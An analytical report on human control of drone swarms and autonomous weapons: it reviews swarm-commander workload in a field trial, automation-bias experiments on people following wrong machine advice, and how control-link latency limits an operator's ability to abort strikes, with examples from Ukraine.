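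The robots were small quadcopters and wheeled ground vehicles. They searched the town for information, used it to locate a "high-value target", and then tried to secure the target. Simulated enemies could disable the robots. The swarm commander sat or stood in a nearby building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town.

The commander rarely steered the robots. The team had written a mission plan divided into phases, and the commander started each phase. To respond to events, the commander issued orders such as "survey this building". Software then picked suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task automatically.

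Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project since 2017, had helped develop the system and used its headset for several hours a week. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training might do worse, and two people are too few to show how much individuals differ.

The figure of 100 vehicles includes simulated ones. In the shifts with one commander and workload data, the team had at most about 90 real vehicles ready. On 16 November, for example, it had 91, and 74 of them moved out in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander sent out 103 different real and simulated vehicles during the shift. The shift with 140 real vehicles had two commanders. Simulated vehicles looked much the same on the commander's display, but they were easier to manage because they never got in one another's way. Ninety real vehicles is still far more than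 anyone managed in the laboratory studies of individually tasked vehicles.

The swarm's single commander also had help from a crew. Crew members changed batteries, monitored safety and ran the software that passed on the orders. A team member sometimes told the commander which building to survey.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

The commanders wore chest straps that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and microphones that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate on a scale of 0 to 100 and counted 60 or above as overload.

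Adams and colleagues say in their abstract that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but in the text they put overload at 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates. (The count is 377, which is nearer 3.1%.) At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

Both descriptions are fair, because overload occurred in eight of the twelve measured shifts but most spells were short. Some periods were much worse than the average. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of the exercise came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes.

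An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues didn't measure the commander's visual workload. They used a fixed value instead, the average from a model of a person supervising one large drone. The estimate therefore couldn't rise when the commander had more to look at, even though the job was mostly visual. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around its average. Stress probably pushed some estimates too high, because it raises heart rate. Given these problems, the 3.2% could be too high or too low.

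The commanders' own accounts don't match the sensor estimates well. The commander with 70% of the overload estimates did not recall ever being too overloaded to perform. The other commander, who had far fewer, described feeling "red lined" at times. An experimenter also asked for ratings about every ten minutes, but these questions could miss a short crisis. One question due during a period of overload was never asked because of a distraction.

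### What caused the overload

Workload depended less on the size of the swarm than on how much of it needed a person's attention. The longest period of overload came when the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the radio network kept failing. Half an hour later, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

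On the visitors' day, the commander became overloaded when robots blocked one another near the launch area and the commander stepped in to free them, and again when trying to work out which drones had finished their tasks, which had been knocked out and which needed batteries. Talking to other team members added to the load, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and asking for a new task.

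Choosing robots one at a time was particularly hard. The software that normally assigned them didn't distinguish between real and simulated drones, and in one shift a commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. Both commanders said this kind of selection raised their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

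Running the prepared plan, by contrast, took little effort. One commander described great anxiety at the start, because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences, but not much work. The commander had no real way to change the plan from the headset when new information came in, so he or she had to issue separate orders, which made up much of the work.

### Why the trial does not settle the weapons question

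The trial is good evidence that software can take over flying and navigation without leaving the commander constantly overloaded. This supports automating those tasks, since a commander who isn't steering has more time for other decisions. The trial didn't test whether the commander would use that time well to judge targets.

The targets were printed tags, similar to QR codes, stuck on walls and boxes. Each tag stood for something, such as an enemy fighter, a civilian or a bomb. A robot's camera read the tag, the software looked up its meaning, and an icon appeared in the commander's headset. If the robot read the tag correctly, nobody had to judge what the target was. A real person at a window has no tag and may be holding a rifle or a broom. Adams and colleagues accept that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload.

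The commander also had to rely mainly on the icon for evidence about a target, because there were few other ways to check it. In earlier exercises, the programme had found live video not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, there was no contact at all.

The designers assumed that the commander would have a reliable connection with little delay. The network failed repeatedly, even with no enemy trying to jam it. One commander recalled that the positions on the display had at times been at least half a minute out of date. The team knew this and went on giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. In a test with printed tags, outdated positions confuse a few robots, but if the drones were armed, a civilian could walk into the target area during those 30 seconds.

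According to *GURU*, another DARPA programme, CODE, had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. The aircraft may well have kept operating sensibly, but a commander can't stop an aircraft that isn't receiving commands.

Finally, Adams and colleagues judged success by whether the commanders completed their missions and how hard they had to work, and did not report how many attacks were correct or mistaken. A swarm could attack several of the wrong people and still be counted as completing its mission. The much smaller armed-drone simulation did count such mistakes, and participants made more of them when they were busier.

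### Why there is no single number

The laboratory limit of four to eight vehicles is consistent with the use of roughly 90 robots at Fort Campbell because the people were doing different jobs. The table compares four of the tests.

| Test | Vehicles per person | What the person did | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Cummings | best with 4 to 6 | sent each robot to a destination and did a search task for each object | objects fetched, minus robots lost |
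| Cummings and Mitchell | 4, the only number tested | changed routes and, with most displays, fired the weapons | targets correctly destroyed, with penalties for mistakes |
| Adams and colleagues | about 90 real robots | started planned phases and gave orders to groups | missions completed, and estimated workload |
| Becker and colleagues | 1 to 500, best with about 130 | steered all the robots with one command | time taken to push an object through a maze |

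Becker and colleagues ran an online game in which every robot received the same command, so the player could steer only the swarm as a whole. In another version of the game, players pushing a block did better when they saw only the swarm's average position and spread than when they saw every robot. If each robot carried a weapon, a player with this limited display couldn't tell what any one of them was about to hit.

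The commanders at Fort Campbell worked between these extremes. They could handle a large swarm in groups but struggled when they had to choose robots individually, as laboratory participants always did. Wind, cold and a bad network made some things harder in the field, but the commanders had years of practice and a support crew, while most laboratory participants had an hour or two of training. None of these studies ran the same task in both settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better software and how much from the people or the job.

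A limit on how many armed drones one person may supervise would have to specify how many targets need a decision each hour, what the operator can see of them, how often the link fails and how many mistaken attacks are acceptable. Only two of the experiments described here recorded attacks on the wrong targets. One tested four drones per person and no other number, and the other tried up to eight before its designers settled on four.

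## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Wrong attacks were mostly a side result in the armed-drone experiments. Other researchers have studied the underlying mistake directly, usually with one person doing one task. They give the person advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often the person follows the wrong advice.

### Errors of commission and omission

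Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the operator acts on incorrect output from the software, such as by approving a strike on a bus that it marked as an army truck. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the software didn't flag it. For example, the software may correctly identify an army truck but not flag the ambulance parked beside it, and the operator doesn't look at the video closely enough to notice the ambulance.

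*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. People without the computer did better than people whose computer was very reliable but not perfect. Designers usually add such aids to reduce human error.

Algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's correct advice, can be just as dangerous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it.

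### Why people stop checking a reliable aid

Checking a machine's work is useful only when the machine is wrong. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator does 50 minutes of checking for each error found, and a busy operator will be tempted to skip the checks.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who flies one drone by hand while software searches the video from three others is in that position.

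Another review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias in people doing a single task, though many researchers had believed it occurred only when people had several. These single tasks typically required people to diagnose something rather than monitor it, and the machine's answer was complicated to verify. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a tank is a task of this sort. Lyell and Coiera associate the bias with the mental load of the decision, but they warn that few of the studies statistically compared people using automation with people working without it.

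The review, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users have a reason to keep checking an aid that often fails.

Software that makes more errors can lead to more wrong strikes even when its operator catches a larger share of the errors. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the operator catches 90 of them, 10 get through. If it makes 10 errors and the operator catches only half, 5 get through. An army that adopted better software could therefore improve its accuracy while its operators' control weakened.

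People can also miss an error after looking at everything they need to catch it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice even though they had viewed all the information that contradicted it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A log showing that an operator opened the right video feed is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the target.

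### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary.

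Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

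People's willingness to follow the AI first rose and then fell as their background in the subject increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured that background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the least background changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

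These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they show how often people followed the AI, not how often it misled them. The top of the curve also depends on very few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. About three-quarters scored below a third of the maximum on the combined measure.

People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. This isn't clear evidence about the effect of time pressure, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, and relying on advice is sensible when there is less to see.

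### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
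|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer when the AI's advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because Kahn and colleagues appear to have divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Their totals of 516 and 1,592 are about the number of such rounds. The predicted rates in the last row come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, so they better show how often wrong advice changes someone's mind. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public.

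Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the matched members of the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The difference between the groups remained in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

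The cadets also seemed to consider how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to better-tested advisers would be a good habit with real equipment, provided the description of the testing was accurate.

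The study probably greatly overstates how often participants rejected correct advice. Its figure is about 45% for both groups, far higher than the rate at which they accepted wrong advice, but the totals suggest that it includes every round in which the AI was right and the participant kept their first answer, even if that answer was already correct. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections. That would leave about 30 real ones, not many more than the 20 times they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

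The experiment is also a limited guide to how military reviewers would perform. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, not experienced operators, and typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people were more familiar with AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft doesn't require any knowledge of technology. The experiment didn't test omission errors, since participants could change their answer only if they received advice. It also didn't require anyone to stay alert through a long shift.

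### What these rates would mean for approving strikes

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and people review them one by one as in the survey. At the predicted rates, wrong advice would change the reviewers' minds in about 4 cases if they were like the cadets and in about 9 if they were like the public.

More wrong recommendations would get through than the 4 for cadets and 9 for the public, however, because a reviewer who has independently made the same mistake as the software has no reason to object. Cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft in practice. At that rate, they would agree with about 12 of the 50 wrong recommendations from the start, for a total of about 16. Based on its practice scores, the public would agree with 24 from the start, for a total of 33. The totals could be higher still, because they assume that people and software make mistakes independently,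 and poor light or camouflage could easily mislead both.

The survey's advice was wrong half the time, compared with one time in 20 in this example. If reviewers check less when errors are rare, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, they would catch a smaller share of the 50 errors. But a soldier may check more carefully than a survey participant when a mistake could kill someone, and may have more than ten seconds to do so.

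Approving targets in bulk may well produce worse results than these surveys found. Every participant had to identify the aircraft before seeing advice, and was then reminded of that first answer. An operator who sees twenty targets already marked on a screen, with one button to approve them all, has no first answer to compare with the software's. The labels may also shape what the operator sees in the image. Neither survey showed participants the advice first, so the size of this effect is unknown.

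Requiring operators to judge each target before they see the software's answer would make their review more independent, but it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

People can still follow bad advice after making their own judgment first. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants gave their own answer, heard a robot's opinion, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The first had 135 participants, and the second, run online, had 423.

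Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or allies. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had also reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

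When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, they reversed it 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final decisions to fire or hold back changed about as often as their identifications.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by displaying its answer in a text box. The result therefore doesn't depend on the robot being lifelike, and the text box is much closer to what a weapon operator would see.

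People were less likely to change their minds after the robot disagreed if their first answer had been right, and they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. They were also more confident in the answers they kept despite the robot's disagreement (about 66% on average) than in those they reversed (about 49%). Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so most of them probably thought they were correcting a mistake when they changed an answer.

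These rates are much higher than the 8.3% and 18.2% in the aircraft survey. One reason is that Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the machine disagreed, while the survey's rates appear to include cases in which both made the same mistake. Another reason is that people in the survey's easier rounds could compare the visible parts of the aircraft with a guide, while participants in the strike simulation had only their memory of a symbol that had gone. An operator who sees only a box marked "tank" would also have no way to check.

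Holbrook and colleagues say their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". They designed it to make people uncertain about a grave decision, and it wasn't particularly stressful. They call for further tests with soldiers, police officers and medical staff. The results are evidence that uncertain people defer to confident-sounding advice even when they believe a life is at stake, but the percentages would probably differ for trained operators with live video.

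People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, several participants doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a training scenario for drone operators in which people accepted an AI's advice more readily when it respected ethical principles. But an operator who would refuse an openly immoral recommendation might still approve a strike on a bus that the software had labelled a truck, because nothing about the recommendation would look immoral on the screen.

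### Whether a heavy workload makes the bias worse

Experiments on flying, prescribing and simulated strikes all show people following bad advice or doing worse with an imperfect aid. There is much less evidence on whether this becomes more common as workload rises. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is one of the few studies to vary both workload and the machine's errors.

In one experiment, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each list of requested medicines included one that would be dangerous for that patient. In some cases the software correctly warned about it. In others, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead, so students could make both an error of omission and an error of commission. A third group of cases had no warnings. The students could look up every drug in a built-in reference, and the researchers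 had told them to always check the warnings against it.

Lyell and colleagues varied the workload by using short cases with 3 medicines and long ones with 8 medicines and nearly three times as much information. They also interrupted some of the short cases with a dose calculation. The table shows how many of the 120 students made each error.

| Error | No software | Correct software | Wrong software |
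|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, short case | 55 | 9 | 95 |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, long case | 58 | 11 | 90 |
| Left out a safe medicine, short case | 4 | 5 | 83 |
| Left out a safe medicine, long case | 15 | 12 | 77 |

The automation bias was very large. In the short cases, 95 students missed the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it, while 55 missed it without the software, though they could consult the same reference either way. Still, correct warnings helped so much that the software would have to miss the danger in more than half of all cases before students missed more dangerous medicines with it than without it. That calculation assumes that students would not check more carefully as the software's failures became common. It also leaves out false warnings, which led most students to drop a medicine the patient needed.

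Neither longer cases nor interruptions significantly changed the bias. This is the best evidence here that automation bias doesn't simply grow with workload, but it is weak evidence about an overloaded weapon operator. Without software, about as many students missed the dangerous medicine in long cases as in short ones, so the extra information may not have strained them much. When the software was wrong, so many students made the error in short cases that the number had limited room to rise in long ones. A longer case with one interruption is also very different from a queue of targets that disappear after a few minutes.

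*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports an experiment that varied an aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. A highly reliable aid made people more accurate on the hard task but made no difference on the easy one. On the hard task, people with a less reliable aid did about as well as people with none. Greater difficulty can therefore also make a good aid more valuable, but this may not hold when the difficulty comes from having too many decisions to make at once.

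Reviewers may need more time to catch a machine's errors. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, participants used an aid that was right 80% of the time, and they were slower and less accurate when it was wrong. They may have slowed down because they sensed a problem and stopped to think, which an operator with a growing queue may not have time to do.

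*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people managing uncrewed vehicles used automation no more accurately when they could see how confident it was in its advice. In earlier studies where this information did help, participants had another task to do at the same time. The paper suggests that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to verify the advice, and recommends testing this.

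The armed-drone simulation in the previous section comes closer to a realistic workload. Its participants attacked more cancelled targets in busier sessions, but they did so because they missed a message from headquarters, not because they overlooked a mistake in the software's choice of target. A direct test would give trained operators hours of recommendations with a few planted errors, including dangers that the software failed to flag, and vary how fast the recommendations arrived. It would also compare operators who have to approve each strike with operators who can only veto it. None of the experiments described here did this, so the rates from the aircraft survey apply at best to a reviewer with one target to look at and nothing else to do.

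## Measurements of delay between operator and weapon

Participants in those experiments saw a current picture, and their answers took effect at once. With a real drone, both the picture and the command arrive after a delay.

Suppose a bus pulls up beside a truck that a drone is about to hit. The camera records the bus, and in a digital system a chip compresses the video. A radio, cable or satellite link carries the picture to the operator's equipment, which decodes and displays it. The operator has to notice the bus, decide to abort and press a button. The command then travels back, and the drone starts to turn away. The whole sequence takes

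T = picture delay + human time + command delay

Round-trip latency is the sum of the picture delay and the command delay. Whether the drone turns away in time depends on this total, so the split between the two delays matters little.

### Where the delay comes from

Radio waves cover 15 kilometres in a twentieth of a millisecond. But according to a comment on Hezbollah's drones published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, pilots flying drones that far by radio have to allow for some latency in the video, while pilots using a long fibre-optic cable notice none. Signals travel more slowly through glass than through air, so the difference probably comes from the equipment, for example from resending data lost to interference.

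Each relay adds a little delay as it handles the signal. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) describes Russian drones that pass control signals from one to the next, which greatly extends their range. Russia used this method to attack a passenger train in Zhytomyr, about 140 kilometres from Kyiv.

Distance adds much more delay for aircraft controlled through geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Travel up to the satellite and back down alone takes a signal about a quarter of a second. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the typical one-way delay for aircraft flown beyond the horizon at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, including the ground networks. A round trip therefore takes 0.5 to 2 seconds.

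Starlink's satellites orbit only a few hundred kilometres up. A drone developer interviewed by the trade magazine UST Media puts Starlink's latency at 50 to 100 milliseconds. Even if that figure covers only one direction, the round trip takes at most 0.2 seconds, though the camera and display may add further delay.

### How far a drone travels in that time

The table converts each delay into the distance travelled by a drone flying at 30 metres a second and by the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sets record with 2000 km remote drone control from abroad* gives the Sting's speed as over 340 kilometres an hour, or about 94 metres a second.

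| Delay | Distance at 30 m/s | Distance at 340 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3 m | 9 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 7.5 m | 24 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 47 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 45 m | 142 m |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 189 m |

These distances don't include the operator's reaction time. If the operator needs one second to notice the bus and press the button, a round-trip delay of 1.5 seconds brings the total to 2.5 seconds, during which the drone travels 75 metres at the slower speed. If the bus appears when the drone is closer than that, the operator cannot abort the strike in time. Even with no link delay, the operator could not abort the strike if the bus appeared in the last 30 metres, because the drone covers that distance in the one second the operator needs to react.

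Pilots of small drones care about much shorter delays. According to Oscar Liang's *FPV Drone Latency Explained*, a guide for hobbyists, a drone flying at 45 metres a second covers 0.45 metres in 10 milliseconds. That distance could decide whether a racing drone clears a gate, but a 10-millisecond delay would rarely affect a person's ability to call off an attack.

If the drone and its target both move steadily, the pilot can aim ahead and largely cancel out the delay, so the distance travelled during the delay isn't the same as the pilot's error. Aiming ahead becomes less reliable when either one moves unexpectedly.

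### Steering with a delay

Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing* describes US Navy simulator tests in which engineers added delays while operators landed two types of drone, the Pioneer and the Predator, to find the point at which the operators lost control. The simulated drones crashed hundreds of times. For comparison, the pilot of an F/A-18 fighter feels or sees the result of moving the controls in less than a tenth of a second. One Pioneer operator said a crash began when the drone didn't respond to a command and he gave it more. "Then it all catches up and I overcorrect the other way," he said.

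Milliman reports no breaking point, because the engineers were still analysing their data. Thirtyacre's experiment gives figures for a much faster kind of flying. In a virtual-reality simulator, 29 fighter pilots each flew 12 dogfights, 348 in all. Half the fights began with the two aircraft flying toward each other at 450 knots, and half with them side by side at 250 knots. The simulator delayed the pilot's commands by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds. Near the end of each fight, Thirtyacre scored the pilot's position from 1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of it).

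A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. Thirtyacre cites similar research on ground vehicles, in which trained drivers did about as well with a delay of 0.2 seconds as with none. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or stopped short of it, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, they often flew into the ground.

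The decline was uneven. In the fast fights, scores barely changed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. Thirtyacre explains that pilots in these fights could hold one long, steady turn, during which a delay is noticeable only when the turn tightens or loosens. The slow fights required constant changes of direction. This difference supports the point about predictable motion and suggests that a delay tolerable against a drone cruising toward a city might not be tolerable against a van dodging between houses.

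The pilots also had a better aircraft than their computer-controlled opponent and could often turn out of a bad position. They kept an advantage on average even with the longest delay. Thirtyacre therefore treats the fall in the scores, rather than the scores themselves, as the finding.

Taken at face value, these results suggest that control through a geostationary satellite is too slow for dogfighting. The shortest typical round trip, half a second, is twice the delay that made no difference, and the longest exceeds the delay at which pilots hit the ground. But the quarter-second figure shouldn't be treated as a safe limit for attack drones, because the score measured a general position in a dogfight, whereas an FPV pilot aiming at a vehicle may have only a metre or two to spare.

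### Moving, then waiting

People who operate machines through a delay often adapt by making a small movement, waiting until the picture shows the result, and then making the next one. Researchers call this move-and-wait. It stops errors from piling up, as they did for the Pioneer operator, but the job takes longer. The method suits a ground robot or a hovering quadcopter, but not an aircraft that has to keep moving to stay in the air.

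Thirtyacre thinks the fighter pilots did something similar while moving. With longer delays, they spent most of their time working out their own position, choosing a manoeuvre and trying to complete it, and only occasionally returned to observing. This is an interpretation of how they flew, since the experiment didn't measure attention. If the interpretation is right, delay adds to workload and leaves less attention for judging the target.

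### Constant and variable delay

Each of Thirtyacre's fights had one fixed delay, but the delay on real networks varies. With a constant delay of half a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second is always 15 metres ahead of its picture, and a pilot can learn to allow for that. If the delay varies between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds with the same average, the drone may be anywhere from 6 to 24 metres ahead, and the pilot cannot tell how far.

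Practice with one delay could mislead a pilot when the delay changes. The Pioneer operator in Milliman's article had to pull over while driving home from a test because everything seemed to happen faster. Navy rules already barred operators from flying a real drone for 24 hours after a simulator session. One operator's experience is weak evidence, and neither the Navy's tests nor Thirtyacre's compared a variable delay with a constant one of the same average length. Still, a manufacturer's figure for typical latency gives little information about the longest delays, and an attack may coincide with one of them.

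### Handing the steering to software

Terminal guidance, or an autopilot that flies to a chosen destination, reduces the effect of delay because the onboard software doesn't have to wait for the link. Thirtyacre recommends more limited automation for remotely flown fighters. The aircraft would manage its own speed, and a predictive display would show the pilot where the aircraft will be once the latest command takes effect.

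Another aid, described in *Augmenting camera images for operators of unmanned aerial vehicles*, calculates which patch of ground the camera is covering and shows it on a 3D model of the terrain, so the operator can tell where the camera points without waiting for the next picture. Both aids predict only the operator's own aircraft or camera, so neither can show a person who has walked into the scene since the last picture.

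An operator can therefore approve an attack based on a scene that has since changed, though the link delay is seldom the main reason. A bus driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 14 metres in one second, and would have travelled more than 400 metres during the half-minute lag at Fort Campbell. An operator who studies a target for a minute on live video will usually see the bus coming, with or without a one-second delay, but one who studies a still image won't. Time spent in a queue makes that image even older.

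The drone's flight after the operator selects a target can take longer than any of these delays. If the target is a truck two kilometres away and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, it arrives 67 seconds later. While the link works, the operator can still abort the strike until the last few seconds. If the link fails just after the target is selected, the last chance to abort comes more than a minute before impact.

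The largest effect of latency on human control may therefore be indirect. A half-second delay has little effect on a decision that takes a minute, but it makes manual steering difficult, which gives designers a reason to automate the last part of the flight.

### Moving Ukraine's pilots away from the front

Russian forces hunt drone pilots, and The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine needed to take its operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

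The first part of that plan moved quickly in 2026. On 24 March, a former minister announced what he called the first confirmed remote interception of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russian Drones From Miles Away* adds that remote control extends one crew's coverage from about 20 kilometres to 100. In April, Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, said a pilot in a hotel had shot down two Shaheds from 500 kilometres away. More than ten manufacturers had adopted the technology by 23 April, when Fedorov announced its wider use, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026).

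Wild Hornets also advertised a demonstration flight in which a pilot abroad controlled a drone in northern Ukraine from 2,000 kilometres away. The Kyiv Independent's *'Incredible record'* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the flight took place or what the target was. Marian Zablotsky, a member of parliament, says he flew an interceptor from the same distance.

None of these announcements included a measured delay. UNN's *Ukraine demonstrated combat drone control at 2000 km* (2026) calls delay a key challenge for such systems but says the developers disclose no technical details. The distance itself should add little delay, because light in a fibre-optic cable covers 2,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second. An internet connection of that length therefore adds roughly 0.02 seconds to the round trip, plus any delay from the network equipment. If the delay of the whole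 system is close to the figures quoted for Starlink, it is below the quarter-second that Thirtyacre's pilots hardly noticed.

Software also does the part of the job that delay would hurt most. The Financial Times, in *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* (2026), describes an interception run from a basement in Kyiv, 200 kilometres from the drone. Two minutes into the flight, the pilot armed the drone by switching off its safety mechanism. Software then marked a Russian drone with a green square and guided the interceptor toward it until the picture cut out. The article describes no human decision after the arming, though the pilot may have approved the target once the software marked it, or could have aborted.

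Delay matters less when the target is an uncrewed drone in the air than when it is on a road. Ukraine now also controls strike drones from long distances. Farrell (2026) reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* that a regiment in the south launches the Zozulia, a drone the size of a small car, for pilots who may be anywhere in the country. The regiment also uses the Hornet, an American-built drone, with a Starlink terminal. Ukraine's Hornets hit fuel and supply trucks on roads in occupied territory, where a delayed picture could keep the pilot from seeing a civilian car in time.

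### Safety and rest against delay

An extra tenth of a second of delay is a small drawback for a pilot who would otherwise sit within range of Russian artillery. In *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, an officer of the Orion unit says that leaving the front gives a pilot "effectively 100% protection against being struck". The unit has flown a supply mission from more than 1,100 kilometres away. The people who prepare and launch the drones are still in danger, and Farrell describes a launch crew sheltering in a dugout as Zozulias took off.

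Distance should also help judgement, because a pilot at a desk can work in shifts, sleep in a bed and ask a colleague to look at the screen. One of Farrell's crew members, who used to fly smaller drones much closer to the front, finds the work "a lot easier" now. But these accounts come from units and companies that favour the technology, and none compares the decisions of distant pilots with those of pilots at the front.

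It is also uncertain how armies will use the advantage. Lyuba Shipovich, co-founder of a Ukrainian organisation that promotes uncrewed vehicles, told the Financial Times that a few very skilled operators could sit underground in Kyiv and launch interceptors from boxes around the country. In the same article, the head of the company behind the Kyiv test hoped to make flying so simple that operators would no longer need months of training. A skilled operator at a quiet desk may well exercise more control than an exhausted pilot in a trench, even if the picture arrives slightly later. That gain may be lost if the operator is barely trained and switches between several drones, which UNN already lists as a possible benefit.

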